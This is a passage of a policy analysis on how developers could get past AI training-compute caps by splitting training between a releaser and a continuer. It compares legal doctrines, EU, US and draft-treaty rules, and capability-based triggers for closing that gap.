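Banks in the US must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split a payment into smaller ones to avoid the report. Before then, courts in several parts of the country did not treat this as a crime, according to *Structuring*, a section of the U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual for prosecutors. A compute cap that doesn't address splitting a training run could leave the same gap.

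In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much prosecutors must prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 from blackjack and came to pay with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report the cash payment but could take a cashier's check without a report. He went from bank to bank, buying a check for less than $10,000 at each. He admitted doing this to avoid the reports but said he had not known that splitting the money was illegal.

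The Court held, by five votes to four, that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew his conduct was unlawful, because the law set criminal penalties for people who violated it "willfully". The majority pointed out that people have innocent reasons for splitting cash. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to make a tax audit less likely, and somebody else might fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars.

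After the ruling, the government had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew about the ban. People already convicted asked the courts to reopen their cases. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offense that September. Since then, prosecutors have only had to prove that the defendant split the money to avoid the report, so the Court's shopkeeper would probably be guilty today.

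The two standards differ little for A and B, because a company that can run ten thousand H100s for two months has lawyers who know what the cap says. The regulator could also add a warning about splitting to the forms that developers file. The Treasury once considered requiring banks to warn customers about the cash rule, but dropped the idea.

Purpose is harder to prove. The shopkeeper's deposits reveal hers, since she has more than $10,000 in hand and deposits only $9,500. A also stops at 95 percent of the limit, but the cap requires A to stay below the limit, so the offense would have to concern A's plans for what happens after release. Prosecutors would need something like a message in which A's managers agree to publish at 9.5×10^25 so that B can continue training the model to 1.45×10^26.

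The offense could also cover a hopeful release, in which A has no arrangement with anyone. A person can break the cash law alone by splitting a payment, and the law also punishes attempting it or helping someone else do it. If A's internal documents show that it published the weights to get a model past the cap, A would be guilty even if it never spoke to B. But convicting A would leave the weights public, and B's own training would still be legal under the exemption.

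B could also be guilty on its own if it picked A's weights to get past the cap. But B could easily answer that starting from A's model saves 9.5×10^25 FLOP, and that any sensible company would do the same to save money, with or without a cap.

### The step-transaction tests in US tax law

Americans may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as the law allows, but a court can treat a series of formally separate steps as one transaction and tax it accordingly. A compute regulator could similarly require B to count both A's run and its own if they were really one run, and nobody would need to prove a crime. Courts use three tests to decide whether steps belong together.

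Under the binding-commitment test, a court combines the steps if the parties were already legally bound to take the later ones when they took the first. The test would combine A's and B's training if, before A published, B had signed a contract to continue it. This gives nearly the same result as counting formal partners as one developer, and it is just as easy to avoid. A could give B an option to continue instead of an obligation, or put nothing in writing.

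Under the interdependence test, a court combines the steps if the first would have been pointless without the rest. This works well for a company that exists only on paper for a few days during a merger, but badly for A's model, which may be the strongest that anyone can lawfully train and is useful to millions of people even if nobody continues training it. The test would cover A only if A published something of little use by itself, such as a raw model not yet trained to follow instructions, or the working files needed to resume an interrupted training run. Researchers want both of those too, so publishing either would not be conclusive.

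The end-result test is the broadest. Under it, a court combines the steps if the parties intended them from the start as parts of one plan to reach a particular outcome. It covers a verbal agreement between A and B to produce a model trained with 1.45×10^26 FLOP, whether or not they sign a contract. But applying the test requires evidence of the plan. If A only hoped that somebody would continue training, and B decided to do so after reading about the release, the test doesn't combine the steps because A and B had no shared plan.

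| | A and B have a contract | A and B have an informal plan | A hopes someone will continue | Ordinary release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | one run | two runs | two runs | two runs |
| Interdependence | usually two runs | usually two runs | usually two runs | two runs |
| End result | one run | one run, if there is proof | two runs | two runs |
| Offense of splitting to evade the cap | A and B guilty | A and B guilty, if there is proof | A guilty, if there is proof | B guilty only if it meant to evade the cap |

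Tax courts can decide years later and collect the tax with interest, but if a compute regulator counts the two runs together only after B has finished, the model already exists and B may have published it. B should therefore have to ask before it starts, much as companies ask the tax authorities how they will treat a merger. A developer planning to add a large amount of compute to a published model would describe its dealings with the releaser and wait for permission to start its compute count from zero.

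### Proving a plan or presuming one

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not require proof of intent. Under Article II, anyone who develops AI without authorization and in breach of the treaty's training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." The draft definition gives the accused no way to rebut this assumption.

That presumption does not help against A and B, at least under a cap that exempts published weights. It applies once somebody has broken a limit, and neither of them has, unless the regulator first adds their runs together. The regulator would need a different presumption, one that infers a plan from the links between two companies. The draft treaty forbids governments from breaking up or reassigning large groups of chips to keep them out of monitored facilities. The article on training has no equivalent rule against dividing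 a run, though its separate limit on further training of finished models would restrict B directly.

Scher and colleagues also quote a broader standard from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" other countries to acquire nuclear weapons. They consider it too weak for superintelligence. It would cover more of A's conduct than the tests of intent do, because A could encourage strangers it had no plan with, for example by offering a prize for the best continued version. "Assist" is harder to limit. Publishing strong weights assists everyone who trains them further, so the word, read literally, would ban A's release.

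A presumption based on links would need a list of the links that count. Four kinds of evidence would help a regulator, though each has innocent explanations.

Advance access is probably the easiest sign of partnership to put a date on. If B reserved ten thousand chips for the week after A's release, or adapted its software to the model before A released it, B knew about the release in advance. But developers often show new models early to the companies that will host them or make the chips they run on, so that everything works on the day of release.

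B's use of unreleased material is stronger evidence. If B trains on A's private data, or continues with A's unpublished settings and working files, it must have got them from A or from somebody who took them.

Funding covers investments, discounted chips and any share of B's revenue that goes to A. Funding alone is weak evidence that A and B are partners, because large cloud and chip companies have invested in many AI developers that compete with one another. A payment that depends on B's finished model is much stronger evidence than a general investment.

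Shared staff could mean A's engineers advising B during the run, or a director who sits on both boards. Researchers who change jobs are a weaker sign. An engineer who left A a year ago knows how A works, but could not have agreed to a plan made after leaving.

Some relationships would be hard to classify, such as the commercial partnership that Moonshot AI said it had with Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Moonshot's model. Permission to use a finished model commercially isn't an agreement to develop one together, so Casper and colleagues might not treat the two companies as one developer. If a financial tie alone created a presumption that they were, the companies might have to explain their relationship.

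The auditable report that Casper and colleagues propose would include a justification for every exemption. B could state in that justification, under penalty, whether it had any of these links with A. A false statement would then be an offense, and prosecutors could prove it with a bank record or an old contract, without showing what A and B intended.

### The risk to ordinary open releases

The more a rule relies on suspicious links, the more often it will accuse companies that had no plan. Suppose a regulator reviews 20 large continuations in a year, of which two are planned handovers and 18 are ordinary. Suppose also that early access turns up in 80 percent of planned cases and 20 percent of ordinary ones. If the regulator made an accusation whenever it found early access, it would average 1.6 correct accusations and 3.6 wrong ones, so more than two-thirds would be wrong.

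If the regulator required two equally reliable and independent kinds of evidence, it would make accusations in about 1.3 planned cases and 0.7 ordinary ones, so about a third of its accusations would be wrong. With three kinds, about an eighth would be wrong, but the regulator would miss half the planned handovers. The real figures are unknown, and links tend to occur together, since a company that invests in B may also give B early access. A second link would then be weaker evidence than this calculation assumes.

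A false accusation does less harm if the company can answer it. Under the EU AI Act, a model that exceeds the compute threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but its provider can argue that it does not. The European Commission's guidelines require the provider to supply the evidence. The Commission must give the provider a hearing before rejecting its arguments, and must explain its decision. The provider's duties continue in the meantime.

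Under a cap, B could answer a similar presumption with dated records showing, for example, that before it chose A's weights, it compared several open models after A's release, bought its own data and booked its chips for other work. B would lose some time while the regulator decided, and its chips would sit idle or do something else. This would be a real burden, but only for a few companies, because a modification the size of B's needs thousands of chips, far more than ordinary fine-tuning. The regulator could ignore every small modification, so most people who adapt open models would never have to deal with it.

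The releaser's position is more awkward, because a good open release often comes with documentation, technical help and early copies for the companies that will use it. If such help counted as evidence of a plan, A's lawyers might advise it to publish the weights and answer no questions. This would make open models less useful to researchers, even though the exemption would keep A's compute from counting toward their totals. A regulator could reduce the problem by ignoring help that A offers to everyone on the same terms, while still counting private help to one company that is about to train at large scale.

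### When there is no plan to prove

Most of these tests fail when A releases weights, whether or not it hopes others will continue training them, and B, a stranger, does so. A and B never dealt with each other, so a search of their files would find no contract, payment or shared engineer. Lengthening the window, widening the definition of an affiliate or lowering the standard of proof makes no difference to B.

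If a law treated B's knowledge that it would exceed the cap as proof that it intended to, the law would in effect make B count A's compute. B knows that A's model took 9.5×10^25 FLOP, because A published the figure, and that adding 5×10^25 will bring the lineage over the cap. Every well-informed continuer has the same knowledge, so the exemption would survive only for companies that did not know how much compute their starting model had used. That would give A a reason to keep the figure secret.

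A does not need a partner if developers with no ties to it will spend large sums to continue training a model it published. How much the exemption matters in practice therefore depends on whether they will.

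## Limiting how much training may be added to an existing model

A modification limit restricts how much compute anyone may add to existing weights, so a regulator does not have to prove that A and B planned this together. A stranger who adds 5×10^25 FLOP to A's weights exceeds the limit just as a partner would. If B exceeds the limit, the law may forbid the training, require B to count A's compute toward its own total, or give B the duties of a model developer.

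### Why small changes could go uncounted

If every later operation counted toward the cap, developers could have too little compute left under it to correct a dangerous fault in a model released just below it. Pistillo and Villalobos object to counting all fine-tuning partly because this would include the fine-tuning that aligns a model with human preferences. They also doubt that regulators could track it all. Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, and fine-tuning sometimes takes less than 0.01 percent of the compute used in pre-training. For A's model, 0.01 percent would be 9.5×10^21 FLOP, which ten H100s could perform in about eleven days.

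Adding a small amount of training also gives the continuer little that the cap was meant to prevent, because Developer A could legally have stopped pre-training 1 percent earlier and done the same fine-tuning itself.

Large additions are rare and expensive. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, so adding 15 percent more compute would cost about $15 million. Few universities or hobbyists would spend that much by accident.

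The added compute, as a share of the original, is still a rough guide to how much a model changes. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a training method called UL2R, with which researchers greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks using only 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training compute. They also describe three families of models that developers improved by fine-tuning with less than a tenth of the original compute, including Minerva, which was trained on mathematical data. Pistillo and Villalobos think such training usually sharpens particular skills and seldom raises general ability. If they are right, a limit on added compute suits a cap meant to hold back general ability, but it would do little to stop someone who wants a model with one dangerous skill.

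### Limits set as a share of the original model

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion for a significant change in what the model can do or the risk it poses. It borrows the idea from its guide to EU product rules, under which important changes to a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product.

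The Commission chose a share of the original model's training compute over a fixed amount because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. By its formula for estimating compute, training on a billion more tokens takes 6×10^21 FLOP for a model with a trillion parameters and 6×10^19 for one with ten billion. A fixed limit would let the developer of the smaller model train on a hundred times as much additional data. With a share, both developers can increase their training data by about the same proportion.

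A modifier that becomes a provider has fairly light duties unless the model poses systemic risk. It must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarize the data it added. The Commission gives no calculation to support its threshold of a third of the original model's training compute, and it wrote in 2025 that few modifications were likely to be that large.

An earlier version, the AI Office's April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, instead set out fixed limits and a separate rule for models just below the threshold. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

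| | April 2025 consultation | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier becomes a provider | above about 3×10^21 FLOP | above a third of the original compute |
| Modifier takes on systemic-risk duties when the original already has them | above about 3×10^24 FLOP | above a third of the original compute |
| Original is below 10^25 FLOP, but the total is above it | systemic-risk duties, if the modifier knew or should have known the original figure | no explicit rule for modifiers |

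The rule in the last row addressed the tactic directly. Suppose A trains a model with 9.5×10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and B adds 3×10^24, bringing the total to 1.25×10^25. Under the April text, B would have had to assess the risks of the whole model. The AI Office reasoned that nobody else would have done so, because A's model was never subject to those duties. Under the final guidelines, B does not become a provider, because it has added 32 percent of A's compute and the cutoff is a third.

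If B adds 5×10^24 instead, it becomes a provider but inherits no systemic-risk duties, because none applied to A's model. B could still have those duties because of what its own model can do. The European Commission gives no reason in its section on modifiers for leaving out the April rule. The April text would also have removed the doubt about whether B has to count A's compute.

If B can neither learn nor estimate A's compute, the Commission sets B's allowance at a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP if A's model has systemic risk and about 3.3×10^22 if it does not. A's model, at 9.5×10^24, is in the second group, so by withholding its figure A could cut B's allowance from 3.2×10^24 to 3.3×10^22, about a hundredth as much. A continuer would therefore want the original developer to publish its figure. It would also benefit from a high figure, because its allowance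 grows with the original model's compute. Under an inherited ledger, a high figure would shrink the allowance.

The Commission also defines training compute more narrowly for models without systemic risk, as the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. In reinforcement learning, generating attempts at a task can use a great deal of compute before any update. B could argue that this compute doesn't count toward the one-third test.

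The Commission has promised to revise the guidelines as the technology changes. It does not appear to have published a 2026 revision of the one-third figure, and it repeats the rule in its FAQ, adding that most fine-tuning falls below it. Some modifications are larger, however, and Cursor says it added roughly three times its base model's compute to make Composer 2.

### Where the 15 percent figure comes from

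Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower limit for the United States, under which fine-tuning compute would count toward the threshold for new models once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. Since B added 53 percent, its model would count as 1.45×10^26 FLOP, but none of the added compute would count if B had added less than 15 percent.

They looked for the smallest addition that measurably improves a model's general ability. In the data from the Chinchilla study, they estimate that random variation in test loss has a standard deviation of about 1 percent. To be 95 percent confident that an improvement is real, an observer needs a difference of about two standard deviations, or 2 percent. The loss L varies as C^−0.15, so the required increase in compute follows from:

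L₂ / L₁ = (C₂ / C₁)^−0.15 = 0.98

C₂ / C₁ = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer therefore needs 14.4 percent more compute to lower the loss by 2 percent, and Pistillo and Villalobos round the compute figure up to 15 percent. By the same relation, adding a third more compute, the Commission's limit, would lower the loss by about 4.2 percent, roughly twice as much.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. If it were 0.10, the developer would need 22 percent more compute, and if it were 0.20, about 11 percent. More precise measurements would also lower the limit, because an observer could detect a smaller improvement. The calculation shows when a change becomes detectable, not whether it is dangerous. Still, it gives a regulator a reason for the limit that others can check and update, and the one-third rule has no such reason behind it.

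### Limits set as a number of operations

California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed threshold for added training. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with less compute than that produced a "covered model derivative".

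This excluded A's model, which had been trained with only 9.5×10^25 FLOP. B used more than 3×10^25 FLOP, but the model it fine-tuned was not a covered model. If A had continued to 1.01×10^26 FLOP before publishing, B's version would have been a new covered model. Because A stopped just below the threshold, neither company's model was covered. A court might have read "trained using" more than 10^26 operations to include both runs, but Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning apparently would not have counted when the starting model was below the threshold.

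The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security briefly adopted a rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that required companies to obtain a license before exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that this count included later training such as fine-tuning.

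Published weights were exempt. Commentators reported that a closed model built on published weights was also exempt if the added training came to no more than 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the original training, whichever was higher. By that account, B could have added 10^25 operations to A's weights without a license, but its planned 5×10^25 would have exceeded the limit. B would not have needed a license if it had published its own version.

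The percentage would not have affected the tactic. Ten percent of the compute used to train any model below 10^26 is less than 10^25, so the fixed number always gave the larger allowance. The rule never took practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it.

Scher and colleagues set much lower limits in their draft treaty. Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training means any run after a model's pre-training, or any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect. The second part of the definition covers the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models and modify them slightly.

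Their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explain the choice further in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, so they set the ban somewhat below the training compute of recent open models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10^24 FLOP). They also wanted a margin for better training methods, because they expected it to be a year or two before the treaty took effect. They concede that any such number is a gamble. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

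Under Article IV, a developer could add at most 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing model in one run. That is 2 percent of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, and about 10 percent of the compute used to train a new model just below the ban.

### What each limit lets through in one step

A relative limit leaves a gap just below the cap. Let C be the cap, P the original model's compute and x the share that a continuer may add without counting it. The lineage reaches P(1 + x), which exceeds C whenever

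P > C / (1 + x).

A model released below the cap can exceed it through further training that stays within the allowance. If the allowance is 15 percent of the model's original training compute and the cap is 10^26, this is possible for any model released above about 8.7×10^25. With a one-third allowance, it is possible above 7.5×10^25. With a fixed allowance F and a cap C, it is possible above C − F.

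The table applies each design to A's release at 9.5×10^25 under a cap of 10^26, with the treaty's numbers multiplied by a hundred to fit the example.

| Design | Most that B can add uncounted | Lineage total | Gap opens above |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, one-third | 3.2×10^25 | 1.27×10^26 | 7.5×10^25 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15 percent | 1.4×10^25 | 1.09×10^26 | 8.7×10^25 |
| SB 1047 | just under 10^26 | 1.95×10^26 | any release |
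| Diffusion rule, as commentators reported it | 10^25 | 1.05×10^26 | 9×10^25 |
| Draft treaty, scaled up | 10^25 | 1.05×10^26 | 9×10^25 |

B's plan to add 5×10^25 exceeds every limit here except SB 1047's. B would have to scale the plan down, which would make the breach much smaller. One uncounted addition can bring the total to at most C(1 + x), which is 1.15×10^26 under a 15 percent allowance and 1.33×10^26 under a one-third allowance. By the scaling relation, B's loss would be 2 percent lower in the first case and 4 percent lower in the second than the best a single lawful run could achieve. A legislature might accept that, or set the official cap a little lower so that C(1 + x) equals the total it is willing to allow.

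### Repeated modifications

The breach grows when each continuer measures its addition against the version it downloaded. If four companies in turn each add 30 percent to the previous company's model, each stays below a third.

| | FLOP added | Lineage total |
|---|---|---|
| A's release | | 9.5×10^25 |
| First continuer | 2.9×10^25 | 1.24×10^26 |
| Second continuer | 3.7×10^25 | 1.61×10^26 |
| Third continuer | 4.8×10^25 | 2.09×10^26 |
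| Fourth continuer | 6.3×10^25 | 2.71×10^26 |

The final model has almost three times the compute that the cap allows for one model, although nobody has exceeded the limit. If all the training were equally effective, its loss would be about 15 percent lower than A's. Later companies can also add more than earlier ones, since every addition raises the base for the next. If each addition were instead limited to a fixed 10^25, four continuers would reach only 1.35×10^26.

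With a 15 percent allowance for each change, five developers in succession could still double the compute behind A's model. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent "in one instance or in the aggregate". That wording seems to cover additions by different companies, although they do not discuss that case.

The European Commission does not say how its rule applies to a chain either. Its test compares the modification with "the original model", which could mean the version that the second continuer downloaded or A's model. The second reading has some support, because if the first continuer added too little to become the provider of a new model, its version is arguably still A's model. The second continuer should then compare its own addition with A's compute.

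Several companies could also continue training in parallel. If ten companies each trained A's weights further, using 30 percent as much compute as A had used, and someone averaged the ten results, the merged model's training compute would total 3.8×10^26 FLOP, counting A's run once. Averaging takes almost no compute, so whoever merged the models would be far below any modification limit.

### Three ways to repair a relative limit

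A regulator could base everyone's allowance on the compute used to train the first model in the lineage. The allowance would then stay fixed, but successive developers could each use it. If four developers in turn each added a third of A's compute, the total would still reach 2.2×10^26.

The regulator could instead add up all the modifications since the first model and apply the limit to their sum. In the chain above, the first continuer uses 2.85×10^25 of the 3.17×10^25 that a one-third rule allows, which leaves the second only 3.2×10^24. The sum has to include every branch of a merged model, or the ten parallel continuers would escape the limit. The limit also has to be a fraction of the first model's compute. If it were a fraction of each immediate parent's compute, it would grow with each continuation, and the lineage could gradually approach 1.5 times A's original compute.

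Adding up the modifications requires a record of who added what, which involves much of the same paperwork as an inherited ledger. Regulators could exempt the smallest additions, say those below 0.1 percent of the original model's training compute, so that most people who adapt open models would not need to keep records. A hundred such additions would still total less than 10 percent of the original compute.

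Neither repair stops a lineage from exceeding the cap when the published model is just below it, because the lineage's total compute can still reach P(1 + x). A lower limit on published models could prevent this. If nobody may publish a model trained with more than C/(1 + x), the largest permitted additions bring the lineage's total no higher than the cap.

| Rule, with a one-third allowance | Lineage total after four continuers |
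|---|---|
| Each addition measured against its immediate parent | 3.0×10^26 |
| Each addition measured against the first model | 2.2×10^26 |
| All additions together measured against the first model | 1.27×10^26 |
| The same, with published models limited to 7.5×10^25 | 10^26 |

Without the adding-up rule, the release limit would have to be far lower. For the model to stay within the cap after four successive additions of a third, A would have to stop at C/(4/3)^4, or about 3.2×10^25, and a fifth addition would still exceed the cap.

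With both rules in place, B could add 2.5×10^25 to a model released at 7.5×10^25 and finish at 10^26, which any company may lawfully reach alone. The two companies would have shared the cost of a lawful model. The main difference from an inherited ledger is that the legislature, by setting a lower release limit, reserves a quarter of the cap for later developers, whereas the ledger lets A leave them as little as it likes.

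A company that keeps its weights private could train to 10^26, while one that publishes them would have to stop at 7.5×10^25 under a one-third allowance, or 8.7×10^25 under a 15 percent allowance. By the scaling relation, the published model's loss would be about 4 percent higher than that of the strongest private model in the first case and 2 percent higher in the second. This handicap is modest but would apply even to developers whose models nobody continues to train. They could object that the law restricts them because of what strangers might do.

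A release limit, however, has the practical advantage of binding A before publication, when A knows its own total and a regulator can still prevent the release. It does not cover stolen weights or models published before the law took effect. For those, the regulator can rely only on the limit on additions.

### Repeated runs under the draft treaty

The draft treaty has no rule that adds up the compute used in successive modifications. Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with 9.9×10^23 FLOP, just below the ban, and then does ten post-training runs of 9.9×10^22 FLOP, each just below the lower limit for such runs. The post-training doubles the total to 1.98×10^24 FLOP. Read literally, the limits apply to each run, so none of these runs breaks them.

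A government could contest that reading. Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process" that optimizes a model's parameters, including iterative self-play, in which a model repeatedly trains against itself. Ten runs that a developer planned together might therefore count as one. But the draft also describes post-training as a run that follows pre-training, which suggests that a run started after another ends counts separately.

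The approval rules in Article IV are another reason the developer would probably fail. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it in advance and hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The inspectors could see that the fifth run started from the fourth run's weights and stop the series, even though the fifth run itself was small enough.

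The draft is inconsistent about whether runs in this range need approval. In their commentary on Article IV, Scher and colleagues describe them as requiring "reporting but not approval", but the article itself and MIRI's later explanation both require approval. This matters because with reporting alone the ten runs could go ahead unless monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behavior, in which case the treaty's technical body could order a pause.

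The approval rule does not cover training runs below 10^22 FLOP, and developers need not report them. A hundred runs of 9.9×10^21 FLOP would also double the model's compute. The treaty relies on its limits on unmonitored chips to constrain this. The largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility has the computing power of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a cluster needs about a week for 10^22 FLOP, so the hundred runs would take it about two years.

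The 10^23 limit therefore prohibits a single large continuation like B's, which would be five times too big on the treaty's scale. The treaty relies on the inspectors' power to refuse runs to prevent a series of medium-sized ones, and on the restriction on chips to prevent a long series of tiny ones. A national cap that copied only the treaty's two numbers would allow both kinds of series, unless it also required developers to add up the compute used in the runs.

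## Regulating the continued model by what it can do

Under a capability trigger, the law applies to a model based on what it can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Legislators might name a skill, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help, or set a threshold score on a group of tests. The permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's bill would work this way.

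A and B would gain nothing by splitting training between them under such a law. B's model has the same abilities whether one company trained it or five did, so a regulator would not need A's compute figure, a contract between the companies or a record of which models were merged into it. Distillation would not help B either, because the regulator would test the new model however B had made it.

Testing abilities also catches improvements that take little compute, which a compute count would miss. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other later improvements can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. B could make some of those improvements with the 5×10^24 FLOP that an inherited ledger allows. A company that used 5×10^25 FLOP to teach A's model more languages would break the cap, but the model might never become dangerous, in which case a capability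 trigger would not apply.

### The AI Act's route for models below the threshold

The AI Act has a capability trigger alongside its compute threshold. It classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has them. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* summary, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

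The Commission's criteria for designation include the model's size, training data, compute, capabilities and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. The Commission can therefore designate a weaker model that many people depend on.

If the example's figures are divided by ten to match the EU's scale, B could add 3×10^24 FLOP to A's model without becoming a provider, because that is less than a third of A's compute. The Commission could still designate the resulting model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, this power covers models that the Commission had not known about or that their provider failed to report. It is unclear who would then owe the duties, since B is not a provider and A has no control over B's version. If B were the provider, an open license would not exempt it from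 them.

The Act's definition would not work well for a cap, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. The strongest lawful models would all be trained with just under 10^26 FLOP, so both A's model and B's would meet the definition. A law meant to allow A's model and forbid B's needs a fixed description of the abilities it forbids.

There seems to be no public report, up to mid-October 2026, of the Commission designating a model below the threshold. That is weak evidence that it never has, and the Commission's power to impose fines was only two months old. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that it was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies to questions about their safety measures. Such questions do not imply that anyone broke the law. The Act's first enforcement test concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according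 to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission designated ChatGPT in August, but as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, which bases that designation on the number of users, as Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* explains.

### Compute as a filter before testing

Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models to examine, and capabilities to decide what the law then requires. A regulator can count operations early and cheaply, but the count is a crude guide to risk, so Heim and Koessler would attach only light duties to it, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. Capability tests cost more and come later, but they are a better guide to risk, so their results can justify stricter requirements. A compute cap instead attaches the strictest requirement, a ban, to the cruder measure.

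If regulators use these two stages and test only models above a compute threshold, nobody has to test B's model when neither company's count exceeds the threshold. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually used so little. Apart from one small robotics model, the most they knew of was 14 percent of the pre-training compute. With only pre-training counted, B could spend all its 5×10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning and its model would still count as no more than A's 9.5×10^25 FLOP.

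Heim later worked with Erben, Negele and others on a 2025 report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*. It recommends a broader count that includes all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's weights, unless a specific exception applies. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about a fifth of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. When one company continues training another's model, the report would have the second company notify the Commission once it is reasonably certain that the original training plus its own will exceed the threshold. The report is outside advice and does not represent the Commission's position.

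Erben and colleagues also consider alternatives to counting compute, including a threshold based on the cost of training, which would be about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. Regulators would have to adjust it as computing became cheaper, and decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments. A and B could evade it as easily as a compute threshold, because each would pay for only part of the training.

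The other main alternative is to use scores on standard tests, known as benchmarks, which measure capabilities more directly. But the results depend on how the tester words the questions, and most benchmarks cover narrow subjects. Erben and colleagues suggest combining many benchmarks into one score, fixing the testing procedure, and possibly using the score together with compute. Another study in the same collection proposes judging whether a modified model counts as new by how its behavior has changed.

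Benchmarks could also expose B if it hid that it started from released weights. Erben and colleagues propose investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. If B reported only its own 5×10^25 FLOP, its model would score like one trained with almost three times that compute.

They regard the Commission's power to designate models as a backstop, so the compute threshold need not catch every risky model. They would also raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because regulators can examine only a limited number. More models, including some that B and others had continued to train, would then be covered only if the Commission designated them.

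### The case for limiting compute anyway

Scher and colleagues rely on compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. Heim and Koessler also consider such forecasts unreliable and note that forecasters disagree widely. This is a serious objection to using a capability trigger as a ban, because B will already have built the model by the time it fails a test.

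Scher and colleagues argue that if a model is dangerous merely to run, governments would have to control how people use AI chips as well as how they train models, and that this would take more invasive measures. They also point out that treaties often use numerical limits to avoid disputes over the meaning of words. In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Lawyers could argue for years about whether a model is "capable of serious cyberattacks," but 1.45×10^26 operations is clearly over a limit of 10^26.

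The disagreement depends partly on how suddenly dangerous abilities appear. If they develop gradually, a regulator can set the trigger well below the dangerous level and stop training in time, but if they appear suddenly, it may get no warning. Test loss usually falls smoothly as compute increases, but Heim and Koessler note that particular abilities can jump, or seem to. Some apparent jumps come from scoring only complete successes, which hides partial progress.

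The draft treaty also uses capabilities as a check on training that the compute limits permit. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, monitors could ask for checkpoints and the finished model. If they saw worrying abilities or behavior, the treaty's technical body could pause that run, or every run of the same kind, until it judged that training could safely continue.

### Three moments to apply the trigger

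A regulator could apply a capability trigger before A releases its weights, while B trains or after B publishes.

| | Before A releases | While B trains | After B publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute behind the model | 9.5×10^25 | rises from 9.5×10^25 to 1.45×10^26 | 1.45×10^26 |
| What the regulator must judge | what others could turn A's model into | what each checkpoint can do | what the finished model can do |
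| What the regulator can still stop | the release | the rest of the training, and publication | large-scale use and further training |

### Before A releases

The regulator is concerned with what B could turn A's model into, so testing the model as it stands would not be enough. The most direct way to find out is to train the model further and test the result.

OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss further in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might, and compared it with other models. The further-trained gpt-oss was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than other open models. The researchers concluded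 that releasing gpt-oss would not substantially advance what open models could do. As of March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

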